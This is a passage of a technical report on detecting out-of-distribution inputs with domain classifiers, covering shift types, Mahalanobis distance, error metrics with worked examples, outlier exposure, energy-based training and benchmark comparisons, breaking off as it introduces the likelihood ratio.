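# Supervised domain-label methods for out-of-distribution inputs: why they are accurate and where they fail

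## Domain labels, distribution shift and how a detector is judged

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on examples from the same source as its training data. In use, the model may receive inputs from elsewhere, and its output on them can be wrong with no outward sign of trouble. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, trained a model to write short summaries of BBC news articles. When it was given CNN articles, a common failure was to output "All images are copyrighted" as the summary. The study also included transcripts of casual chat, which are further from the training data than CNN articles because they have several speakers and little in common with a news story. Out-of-distribution detection is the task of noticing such inputs, preferably before anyone relies on the output.

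### What a domain label records

The summariser in this example is the *predictor*, the main model that performs the task. An input is *in-distribution* (ID) if it comes from the distribution that the developers trained the predictor to handle, here BBC articles. Any other input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD).

A *domain label* records which distribution or dataset an example came from, whereas a class label records what the example is. A photograph can have the class label "dog" and the domain label "night-time camera". Domain labels are often free, because someone with one folder of BBC articles and another of chat transcripts already knows the source of every file. A label that follows from the dataset in this way, without an annotator, is an *implicit domain label*. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses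 "implicit label" in a similar way, for training data that come only from the ID distribution or only from an OOD one. Labelling examples by hand costs money. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) cites CLINIC150, a dialogue dataset with 1,200 manually labelled queries that fall outside its 150 supported intents, and contrasts it with the common practice of taking texts from another corpus as OOD.

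An implicit label is less reliable about an input's content than about its source. In *OpenOOD*, a benchmark for detectors, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) used images from the TinyImageNet collection as OOD data for predictors trained on the ten object classes of the CIFAR-10 collection. They first had to remove 1,207 images that belonged to those ten classes.

Definitions of OOD also differ in how much overlap they allow. In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) include any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and labels in training and in use. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) require the OOD distribution to put nearly all its probability where the ID distribution has practically none, as when an animal classifier receives a picture of a car. BBC and CNN articles meet the looser definition but probably not the stricter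 one, because some reports could have appeared on either site. Even the best possible detector will get some of those reports wrong, because their text doesn't show which site they came from. This report uses the looser definition.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that whether an input counts as OOD depends on the task and the training data, not on what the predictor does with it. A summariser trained on BBC articles may do well on some CNN articles and fail on a BBC article. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare traffic sign that belongs to the roads the vehicle was built for but appears in so few training images that the model may never learn it. A detector that finds every OOD input would therefore still miss some of the predictor's errors and would stop some output that was fine.

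Developers use domain labels in two ways. One is to train a detector, called a *domain classifier*, on ID examples and *labelled OOD examples* (the OOD examples available during training), and use its output to decide whether to trust the predictor on a given input. The other is to train the predictor itself to cope with new domains, which is the aim of domain generalisation. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) insist in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that developers must choose deliberately between these goals. If images come from a new hospital, for example, a developer may well prefer a model that still reads them correctly to one that only flags them as different. Most of what follows concerns the detector.

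### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A *distribution shift* is a difference between training data and later inputs. Researchers sort these shifts into two main types. In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes, but the relationship between an input x and its correct label y, written p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The night images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same.

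In a *semantic shift*, new classes appear. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a fox, which may look quite like a dog but belongs to neither class. The formal definition is less settled. Tamang and colleagues define semantic shift as a change in p(y|x), whereas *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it through a change in the distribution of labels, p(y). For text, *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) draws much the same line between "background" and semantic shift. A summariser has no fixed list of classes, so the move from BBC to CNN, and even the move to chat, is best thought of as a change in the inputs.

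Yang, Zhou and colleagues report that most work on OOD detection aims to flag only semantic shift, not covariate shift, because people expect a good predictor to cope with a change of style. They allow exceptions for high-risk tasks such as medical image classification, where a model should perhaps answer only on inputs exactly like its training data. Zhang and colleagues follow the majority and count a blurry photograph of a dog as ID, so a detector that flags it raises a false alarm under their convention. Under the broad definition of OOD above, flagging the photograph is correct if the ID distribution contained no blurry images.

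An implicit domain label marks every difference between two datasets at once, in both subject and style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that existing detectors relied mostly on covariate shift, although their designers meant them to detect semantic shift. A simple probabilistic model of low-level image statistics detected covariate shift almost perfectly. So we can't tell from a high score on a test that pairs one dataset with another whether the detector recognised new classes or only a different camera.

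### Two meanings of "far"

Researchers also grade shifts by size. In *near shift*, OOD inputs closely resemble ID data, and in *far shift* they hardly resemble it. Ren and colleagues sorted their datasets by document type, counting news from other publishers as near and dialogue as far. In the first version of OpenOOD, near datasets differed from the ID data in their classes, and far datasets also had an obviously different style. Its successor uses "near" and "far" as equivalents of "hard" and "easy". The thousand classes in ImageNet, a large image collection, are too varied to group by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues assigned datasets to the two groups according to how well existing detectors did on them. A finding that detectors do better on far shift is then largely a result of how the groups were chosen.

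All of these gradings measure distance from the ID data, but for a domain classifier the distance that matters most is from all the training data, including the labelled OOD examples. Suppose the ID examples are BBC articles and the labelled OOD examples are chat transcripts. A transcript from another chat service is far from the ID data but close to the labelled OOD examples, so the detector will probably flag it. A page of computer code is far from both. The detector was not trained on anything like code, and it won't necessarily reject the page just because it is far from the BBC articles. A test set described simply as "far OOD" may contain no input that is far from all the training data.

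An *unseen shift* is a kind of OOD input that the labelled examples did not include. It can be near the ID data or far from it. In anomaly detection, the search for defects and other irregularities, *Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) makes the corresponding distinction by calling anomalies of a kind seen in training "gray swans" and those of an unseen kind "black swans". In leather inspection, colour stains look very different from folds and cuts, so a detector trained on stains may learn little about folds. But a folded piece of leather is still mostly ordinary leather, so for this detector a fold is an unseen shift near the ID data.

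### The distance detector

The natural comparison for a domain classifier is a *distance detector*, which is fitted only to ID data and flags inputs far from that data. A standard version uses the Mahalanobis distance.

The calculation starts from an embedding, the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an input. Ren and colleagues obtained one for each article by averaging the vectors that the summariser computes for the article's tokens, the words and word fragments in which it reads text. From the embeddings of the training inputs one then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. A new input with embedding x gets the score

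$$(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

The difference x − μ is the step from the average training input to the new one. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ rescales that step, so that it counts for little in directions in which ID data vary widely and for a lot in directions in which they hardly vary. If the embedding were a single number, the score would be the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. (Strictly speaking the formula gives the square of the distance, which leaves the ranking of inputs unchanged.)

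When an embedding has several numbers, the score also depends on how they are correlated. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in the ID data, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but the score of (1, 1) is about 1 and that of (1, −1) is 20. The two numbers almost always move together in ID data, so (1, −1) is a very unusual combination even though each number is ordinary on its own.

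Ren and colleagues note that the score is equivalent, up to constants, to the negative log-likelihood under a Gaussian, a bell curve in many dimensions. The method therefore assumes that ID embeddings form one roughly elliptical cloud. The usual variant for classifiers, which Li and colleagues describe, fits one mean per class and uses the distance to the nearest mean. Ren and colleagues also used a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a second Gaussian fitted to a broad collection of web text. An article then scores high if it is further from BBC news than from text in general.

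Unlike a domain classifier's score, the plain Mahalanobis distance keeps growing as an embedding moves away from the mean in any direction, including directions no one foresaw. It can still miss an input that any person would find unfamiliar, because the input's embedding may land in the middle of the training embeddings. Li and colleagues trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had never required the classifier to tell cats from dogs, so their embeddings overlapped heavily, and the Mahalanobis detector did barely better than chance.

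### Thresholds and error rates

Both kinds of detector give each input an OOD score, which is higher for inputs that seem less familiar. The developer picks a *threshold*, and the system flags every input that scores at or above it and accepts the rest. The two error rates are the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags as OOD, and the *miss rate*, which is the share of OOD inputs that it accepts as ID.

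An invented example shows how they trade off. A detector scores twenty BBC articles and ten CNN articles. Fourteen of the BBC articles score 1, five score 4 and one scores 7. Two of the CNN articles score 3, three score 6 and five score 9.

| Threshold | BBC articles flagged | False-alarm rate | CNN articles accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 of 20 | 5% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
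| 8 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Only the threshold differs between the rows; the detector is the same. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of one BBC and one CNN article. The two CNN articles with a score of 3 each outscore 14 BBC articles, the three with a score of 6 each outscore 19, and the five with a score of 9 each outscore all 20. The CNN article therefore scores higher in 28 + 57 + 100 = 185 of the 200 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.925.

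*FPR95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the single threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the middle row of the table, the detector accepts nineteen of the twenty BBC articles and one in five CNN articles, so FPR95 is 20% despite the high AUROC of 0.925.

The name "FPR95" is ambiguous because "FPR" stands for false positive rate and authors disagree about which class is positive. The first OpenOOD treats ID as positive, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) likewise reports the share of OOD samples taken for ID. OpenOOD v1.5 treats OOD as positive, as does *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which sets the threshold to catch 95% of the shifted inputs and then counts false alarms among the ID ones. Under this convention, catching at least 95% of the ten CNN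 articles in the invented test means catching all ten, which also flags six BBC articles and makes "FPR95" 30%. Anyone who compares figures from two papers has to check first which convention each uses. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write a detector's requirements as a pair of rates instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector", and such a pair should state which inputs each rate is a share of.

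None of these measures reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose a system running at the middle threshold receives 10,000 inputs, ten of them OOD. It catches eight of the ten and raises about 500 false alarms, so fewer than one in sixty flagged inputs is OOD. Lang and colleagues recommend adding the AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, when one class is much rarer than the other. With OOD as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.

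A developer can use held-out ID data to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, and that rate should hold as long as ID inputs keep coming from the same distribution. The developer can't know the miss rate in advance because it depends on which OOD inputs are in the test, as do AUROC and FPR95. A detector that misses 20% of CNN articles may miss almost no chat transcripts but nearly every page of computer code.

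## Choosing the labelled examples and training the detector

To build a domain classifier, a developer first chooses which examples to label "OOD". The ID examples can usually come from the predictor's own training set. The OOD examples can be data similar to what the system will receive in use, a broad sample of other material, or artificial examples. The developer then chooses a loss function, though in the experiments below this choice usually made less difference than the choice of data.

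### Samples of the expected shift

When the developer knows which shift is coming, samples of that shift are the obvious choice. For example, a hospital about to install a second scanner can record some images on it and label them by device. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the OOD inputs in deployment follow the same distribution as the labelled OOD examples, an ideally trained binary classifier ranks inputs as well as any detector can.

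Hodge and colleagues list causes of covariate shift that can serve as a checklist of what to collect. They include cameras that start to blur, sensor mountings that vibrate more as they degrade, software modules that mix up Celsius and Fahrenheit, and rain or fog heavier than the designers anticipated. Some of these are easy to record or simulate, but others are not, and Hodge and colleagues note that some data are too expensive or too dangerous to collect.

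The main drawback is that the detector may learn to detect only the kind of OOD input in its training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, as the only source of labelled OOD examples. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the classifier missed none of the SVHN test images but an average of 73% of the images in seven other OOD sets. House numbers are so easy to tell from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles that the network could separate them without learning anything more general.

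### A broad background corpus

Developers often can't predict which out-of-distribution inputs a model will receive. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, therefore proposed using a large, varied dataset to stand in for them. They used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small web images, for CIFAR and sentences from Wikipedia for text classifiers. For their BBC summariser, Ren and colleagues used 10,000 documents from C4, a corpus of English web text, as a contrast to 10,000 BBC articles.

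This takes little work, because the labels are implicit and the data already exist. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a small fraction of Tiny Images was enough. They also saw some transfer to quite different inputs. A house-number classifier trained with ordinary photographs as OOD examples got better at detecting emojis and letters from street signs.

Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend a large collection that consists mainly of natural images, covers many subjects and has no easily detected technical difference from the ID set. The last condition is easy to break by accident. CIFAR images measure 32 by 32 pixels, so larger images from another collection have to be shrunk first. If the developer shrinks them with a different interpolation method from the one used for the ID images, the network can separate the two sets perfectly by traces of the resizing, and it then fails on new OOD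 sets. The same could presumably happen with text if one corpus keeps its line breaks and the other doesn't. Both sets should go through the same preprocessing, and perfect accuracy early in training is a reason to look for an artefact.

A broad background set doesn't guarantee good detection either. Ren and colleagues also built a detector for an English–French translation model, using general web text as the background. On legal texts its AUROC was 0.485, slightly worse than chance. The legal texts shared more of their vocabulary with the ID data than any other test set did, which may be why every method in the study did badly on them. The results were similar when sentences from C4 replaced the background corpus.

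### Synthetic outliers

Artificial examples need no second dataset, and the crudest kind is noise. Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a binary classifier to separate CIFAR-10 from images of uniform random pixels. Its AUROC was 1.00 on the noise but averaged only 0.46 on seven other OOD sets.

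That result also applies to density estimation, which flags inputs where p(x|ID) is low and appears to need no OOD data. Uniform noise has the same density everywhere, so the ideal classifier between ID data and noise ranks inputs by p(x|ID) alone, as an ideal density estimate would. In this sense, density estimation implicitly uses uniform noise as its OOD examples, which are very unhelpful.

More elaborate methods make outliers that lie close to the ID data. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, start from a trained image classifier and mix the embeddings of two images from different classes:

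$$h_{\text{ood}}=\lambda h_i+(1-\lambda)h_j .$$

Mixing the embeddings of a cat image and a truck image gives a point that belongs to neither class. An auxiliary part of the network learns to place such mixtures nearer the centre of the embedding space than real ID images. Wang and colleagues argue that external outlier collections often do not match the inputs a model receives in use, and that making the predictor accommodate them can lower its accuracy. They report results competitive with methods that train on real outliers. However, their artificial points all lie between ID classes, so these points give no direct information about inputs elsewhere.

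*Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) uses real image content instead. The method scores each patch of a picture separately with an image classifier. It labels a patch OOD if the classifier's confidence in the picture's true class is below 5%, labels it ID if the confidence is above 95%, and discards the rest. In a picture of a penguin, for example, the snow is labelled OOD. With ImageNet as ID data and iNaturalist's nature photographs as OOD data, the miss rate fell from 55% to 15% when the detector was set to accept 95% of ID images. The labels depend on the classifier, though, so a patch of penguin that it fails to recognise is also labelled OOD.

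### Wrong domain labels

An ID set may contain unnoticed OOD examples, and the damage they do depends on what the labelled OOD set contains. Suppose a folder of 10,000 "BBC articles" includes 200 misfiled chat transcripts, and a background sample of 10,000 web pages includes only ten transcripts. Of the 210 transcripts in training, 200 are labelled ID. A classifier that fits these data well will give a new transcript a probability of about 200/210, or 95%, of being ID and will accept it, even though only 2% of the ID labels were wrong. If the labelled OOD set had consisted of 10,000 transcripts, the same 200 errors would have raised the ID probability of a transcript to only about 2%.

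Reviewing the ID examples with the highest OOD scores won't uncover this mistake, because the classifier has learned to give transcripts low scores. A distance detector may do better, since 200 transcripts among 9,800 articles are still a small group some way from the mean.

Hidden OOD examples also distort the threshold. If 20 of 1,000 held-out inputs labelled ID are really OOD, and the detector scores those 20 highest, a threshold that flags 5% of the set will flag those 20 and only 30 of the 980 true ID inputs. The true false-alarm rate is then about 3% instead of the intended 5%. The threshold is higher than the developer intended, so the detector misses more OOD inputs.

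ID examples in the OOD set are usually less harmful. If 100 of the 10,000 web pages are BBC articles, a typical BBC article still has an ID probability of about 99%. The danger is greater for kinds of ID input that are rare in the ID set and common in the background. Developers often filter the background for this reason, but filtering can also remove useful OOD examples. In *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025) removed all birds, aircraft and butterflies from the web images they used to train detectors for classifiers of those three categories. The bird detector was therefore trained without any unfamiliar birds, which were what it had to detect.

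### A binary domain classifier

The most direct way to use the labels is to train a model with one output, the estimated probability p̂(ID|x) that input x is ID. With N ID examples xᵢ and M labelled OOD examples x′ⱼ, the usual loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\hat p(\text{ID}\mid x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\bigl(1-\hat p(\text{ID}\mid x'_j)\bigr).$$

An ID example that the model rates 90% likely to be ID adds about 0.1 to the first sum, and one rated 10% likely adds 2.3. Dividing the sums by N and M gives the two sets equal weight even if one is much larger. The OOD score is 1 − p̂(ID|x).

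Ren and colleagues used the cheapest version, logistic regression on frozen embeddings. They left the summariser's weights alone, took the averaged embedding z of each document, and fitted only a weight vector w and a constant b. The OOD score is

$$w^\top z+b,$$

which is the logarithm of the estimated odds that the document comes from the background. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail this score had an AUROC of 0.997, against 0.651 for the plain Mahalanobis distance on the same embeddings. But it gave news from other publishers much the same scores as casual chat. The relative Mahalanobis distance placed the other news between the BBC articles and the chat, and Ren and colleagues consider it better suited to deciding whether a summary of an unfamiliar article is still worth showing.

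If the predictor is a classifier, the developer can also train it together with the detector. Bitterwolf and colleagues used one network with K outputs for the K classes and one more for p̂(ID|x), with all earlier layers shared, and added the classification loss to the loss above. The domain output can learn from ID examples without class labels. In a test where only 10% of the ID examples had class labels, the shared network did better than Outlier Exposure, which needs those labels.

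### An extra class

A classifier can instead treat "none of these" as class K + 1 and train with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p̂(y|x), where y is the correct class and y = K + 1 for every labelled OOD example. The two natural OOD scores are then the probability of the extra class, p̂(K+1|x), and one minus the highest probability among the K real classes.

They differ because each real class's probability is a product, as both Bitterwolf and colleagues and Pei point out:

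$$p(k\mid x)=p(\text{ID}\mid x)\;p(k\mid x,\text{ID}).$$

The first factor is the probability that the input is ID, and the second is the probability of class k given that it is ID. The second score is therefore high when either factor is low, so it also flags ID images whose class is unclear.

A single extra class for OOD inputs may be too few. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a 2021 dermatology study by Roy and others in which the OOD training images showed skin diseases outside the predictor's list, each labelled with a diagnosis. The model detected unseen diseases much better when each of these training diseases had its own class, with the probabilities of those classes added together, than when they all shared one class.

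### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, adds no output. It trains the classifier to be correct on ID examples and undecided on OOD ones. For an ID example x with class y and an OOD example x′, the loss is

$$-\log\hat p(y\mid x)\;-\;\lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\hat p(k\mid x').$$

The second term is smallest when the classifier gives each of the K classes the same probability, 1/K. The weight λ sets how much this term counts. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text, and classification accuracy hardly changed at these values. The OOD score is one minus the highest class probability. With ten classes, the score is close to 0 for a confident prediction and 0.9 for a uniform one.

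The method detected OOD inputs better than an ordinary classifier's confidence did in every test, all of which used OOD datasets not used in training. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs, the false-alarm rate fell from 35% to 10% with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and from 66% to 14% with Tiny ImageNet.

### Energy-based training

A classifier computes its probabilities from K numbers called logits, f₁(x) to f_K(x), by the softmax function: it takes the exponential of each and divides by their sum. Adding 5 to every logit changes none of the probabilities, so they carry no information about the overall size of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use that overall size as the OOD score. They call it the energy:

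$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{f_k(x)}.$$

Large logits give a low energy, which indicates a familiar input. For example, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave a top probability of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an image of a house number. Their energies differed much more clearly, at −11.19 and −7.11.

The score works on an ordinary classifier, but with labelled OOD examples a developer can also train for it. Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the classification loss, averaged over ID examples x and OOD examples x′:

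$$\max\bigl(0,\,E(x)-m_{\text{in}}\bigr)^2+\max\bigl(0,\,m_{\text{out}}-E(x')\bigr)^2 .$$

The limits satisfy m_in < m_out. If m_in = −23 and m_out = −5, the loss is 3² = 9 for an ID image with energy −20, 2² = 4 for an OOD image with energy −7, and 0 for an ID image with energy −25. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and six OOD test sets, a detector that accepted 95% of ID images missed an average of 33% of OOD images when it used the energy of an ordinary classifier, and 3.3% after this training. Outlier Exposure missed 8.5% in the same comparison, but later experiments did not confirm the energy loss's clear advantage.

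### What the four objectives estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what each method would output if training worked perfectly, with unlimited data and a network able to represent any function. For the binary classifier the answer follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{ID}\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid\text{ID})\,p(\text{ID})}{p(x\mid\text{ID})\,p(\text{ID})+p(x\mid\text{OOD})\,p(\text{OOD})}.$$

Here p(ID) and p(OOD) are the shares of the two kinds of example in training, and p(x|OOD) is the density of the labelled OOD examples, not of inputs that arrive later. The result, q, is the share of training examples identical to x that are ID, so the average loss on them is −q log p̂ − (1 − q) log(1 − p̂), which is smallest at p̂ = q. Where neither set has data, the fraction is 0/0 and q is undefined. An ideally trained extra class has probability 1 − q, which gives the same ranking.

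Energy training leads to that ranking too. At a given x the average penalty is q(E − m_in)² + (1 − q)(m_out − E)² for energies between the two limits, and it is smallest at

$$E=q\,m_{\text{in}}+(1-q)\,m_{\text{out}}.$$

This energy falls steadily as q rises. The classification loss doesn't prevent this, because adding a constant to all logits changes the energy but not the class probabilities.

Outlier Exposure comes out differently. At x, a share q of the examples have their true class as the target and a share 1 − q have the uniform distribution, so the best prediction is a mixture of the two. If c is the highest class probability for x on the assumption that it is ID, the top probability is

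$$q\,c+\frac{1-q}{K},$$

and the OOD score depends on both q and c. (The formula takes the weight λ as part of the balance between the two sets.)

Suppose a blurred photograph might show a cat or a dog, in a problem with ten classes. If p(x|ID) is 0.008, p(x|OOD) is 0.002, and there are equal numbers of ID and OOD examples, then q = 0.008/(0.008 + 0.002) = 0.8 and the binary OOD score is 0.2. With the limits −23 and −5, the energy is 0.8 × (−23) + 0.2 × (−5) = −19.4. If the best guess, "cat", has c = 0.55, the top probability under Outlier Exposure is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2/10 = 0.46, so the score is 0.54. With an extra class, the top probability among the real classes is 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, so the score is 0.56. The table also includes a sharp picture of an aeroplane in a style more common among the OOD examples, with q = 0.6 and c = 0.95.

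| OOD score | Blurred cat or dog | Sharp aeroplane | Less familiar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classifier, or probability of the extra class | 0.20 | 0.40 | Aeroplane |
| Energy | −19.4 | −15.8 | Aeroplane |
| Extra class, one minus top real-class probability | 0.56 | 0.43 | Cat or dog |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.54 | 0.39 | Cat or dog |

If the OOD inputs the detector meets in use resemble the labelled ones, the first two rows give the better ranking, because the class confidence only adds a bias. If they don't, q may be uninformative and the class confidence can help. In the experiment with house numbers as the only OOD examples, combining q with the class confidence cut the average miss rate on the other sets from 73% to 46%.

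Bitterwolf and colleagues also construct a case in which Outlier Exposure must fail. A classifier is trained to identify the country that issued a one-euro coin, with poker chips as the labelled OOD examples. One side of the coin is the same for every country, so the right prediction for a photograph of that side is 1/K for each country. Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to make the same prediction for poker chips, so the two get identical scores. A binary classifier separates them easily. The example is artificial, but the same difficulty will arise wherever many ID inputs are truly ambiguous.

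The value q depends on the mix of examples in training, so it can differ from the probability that an input is ID in use. The photograph with q = 0.8 is four times as likely under the ID distribution as under the OOD one. If one input in 1,000 is OOD in use, the odds that the photograph is ID are 4 × 999 to 1, a probability above 99.9%. Adjusting for the mix doesn't change the ranking of inputs, so the AUROC stays the same.

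### The comparison on CIFAR

Perfect training is a strong assumption, so Bitterwolf and colleagues also compared the methods in practice. The labelled OOD set was OpenImages, a large collection of photographs. All the detectors used the same network design except the Mahalanobis detector, which used models its creators had published. The middle two columns of the table give the average miss rate on OOD sets not used in training, at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. The last column gives the miss rate on CIFAR-100, one of the sets included in the first average. Its hundred classes differ from those of CIFAR-10 but include similar things.

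| Detector | ID data CIFAR-10, average | ID data CIFAR-100, average | ID data CIFAR-10, OOD data CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier's confidence | 53% | 68% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37% | 54% | 57% |
| Binary classifier, shared network | 20% | 32% | 78% |
| The same, combined with class confidence | 16% | 33% | 59% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 19% | 31% | 72% |
| Extra class, top real-class probability | 17% | 33% | 55% |
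| Outlier Exposure | 15% | 35% | 54% |
| Energy-based training | 19% | 36% | 66% |

All the methods that trained on OOD images had much lower averages than the methods in the first two rows, even though the Mahalanobis detector used OpenImages to tune its settings. The methods that trained on OOD images differed from each other by only a few points, and their order changed with the ID data. The energy method may be at a slight disadvantage because it had only ten passes of fine-tuning, while the others trained with OOD images from the start.

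On images that resemble CIFAR-10 (last column), the binary classifier missed more of them than an ordinary classifier with no OOD training. This doesn't show in the averages because they also include sets such as random noise, on which most of the trained detectors made no errors. Methods that use class confidence did better on the similar images but still missed more than half.

Changing the OOD examples affected that column far more than changing the loss did. With Tiny Images in place of OpenImages, the binary classifier missed 25% of the CIFAR-100 images, Outlier Exposure 26% and energy-based training 30%. Those runs also used simpler image augmentation, so the dataset may not account for the whole difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that CIFAR came from Tiny Images, which probably left the networks with fewer superficial differences to exploit. The creators of Tiny Images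 withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it.

Sharing a network between the binary classifier and the predictor also helped. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the shared version missed 20% of OOD inputs on average, against 23% for a binary classifier trained separately. When the developer doesn't know what OOD inputs to expect, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend either an extra class or a shared binary classifier, scored in both cases by the top real-class probability, q × c. This score takes account of confidence and still separates ID from OOD inputs.

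### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly keeps the Outlier Exposure loss and changes the examples or their targets. One line of work mixes ID and OOD images to fill the gap between the two sets. In MixOE, an earlier method on which Shinohara and colleagues build, the training image is a weighted average of an ID and an OOD image, and so is its target:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)x_{\text{out}},\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_{\text{in}}+(1-\lambda)\,u,$$

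where u is the uniform distribution and λ is now the mixing weight. With ten classes and λ = 0.7, the target is 73% for the ID image's class and 3% for each of the others. The classifier should then lose confidence gradually as an image moves away from the ID data.

Shinohara and colleagues mixed the logits instead of the pixels, which on its own made detection worse. On bird species held out from training, FPR95 was 3.5% for MixOE and 12.8% for the new version. Adding a penalty on the difference between the mixed logits and the logits of the mixed image reduced it to 0.8%, but accuracy on the familiar species was then 81.5%, compared with 84.9% for MixOE. The penalty also improved detection in most of their other tests. All the tests used held-out classes from the same three datasets, so they give no evidence about far shift.

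In *AOE*, Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replace the uniform target, which they argue ignores what an OOD image resembles. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, but Outlier Exposure trains the classifier to assign both classes the same probability. Their target is a softened copy of the classifier's own prediction, obtained by dividing the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. If the logits for cat, dog and truck are 0, 0 and 2, the ordinary prediction gives truck 79%, the softened target at T = 2 gives it 58%, and the uniform target gives it 33%. The method learns T during training, with one loss term that pulls the softened target towards uniform and another that pulls the prediction towards the softened target.

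Wan and colleagues support this with a theorem about the gap between average confidence on ID and OOD inputs. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on that gap, so the evidence for the method comes from their experiments. These used the OpenOOD benchmark and measured the share of OOD images that the detector missed when it accepted 95% of ID images.

| ID data | Shift | Ordinary classifier's confidence | Outlier Exposure | Softened targets |
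|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 48.2% | 19.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 31.7% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 54.8% | 30.7% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 58.7% | 54.8% | 46.1% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near | 54.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 35.4% | 35.2% | 33.1% |

The softened targets did better in every row, but usually by two or three points at most. The one large gain, on far shift from CIFAR-100, shrank to about one point when Wan and colleagues switched to a stronger network, WideResNet. Random soft targets, which contain no information about resemblance, produced about half of that gain. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that their targets become almost uniform when the OOD examples resemble none of the ID classes, so the method then adds little.

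The table also gives reasons to doubt that the OOD examples themselves help in general. For CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure cut misses by 24 points on near shift but by only four on far shift. Its labelled OOD examples came from Tiny ImageNet, and one of the two near test sets contained other classes from the same dataset. The detector may therefore have recognised the source of those images as well as their content. MixOE, which did well on birds, missed 51% of near-shift images when CIFAR-10 was the ID data, more than the ordinary classifier. On far shift from ImageNet-200, LogitNorm and T2FNorm missed about 25%, fewer than any method that trained on outliers. These two methods change how the classifier trains on ID data and use no OOD examples.

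## Why labelled OOD examples usually make detection more accurate

Two detectors with the same false-alarm rate can have very different miss rates, depending on which inputs they flag. ID examples show which inputs are rare among ID data, but those inputs may be just as rare among OOD data, in which case flagging them catches very few OOD inputs. Labelled OOD examples show which inputs are common among OOD data. If the OOD inputs encountered in use follow the same distribution as the labelled ones, the Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the rule with the lowest miss rate for a given false-alarm rate, and a domain classifier approximates that rule.

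### The likelihood ratio

In an invented example, a developer sorts news articles into three kinds and counts how common each kind is on two sites.

| Kind of article | Share of BBC articles | Share of CNN articles | BBC share divided by CNN share |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in British spelling | 91% | 14% | 6.5 |
| News in American spelling | 5% | 85% | 0.06 |
| Recipes | 4% | 1% | 4 |

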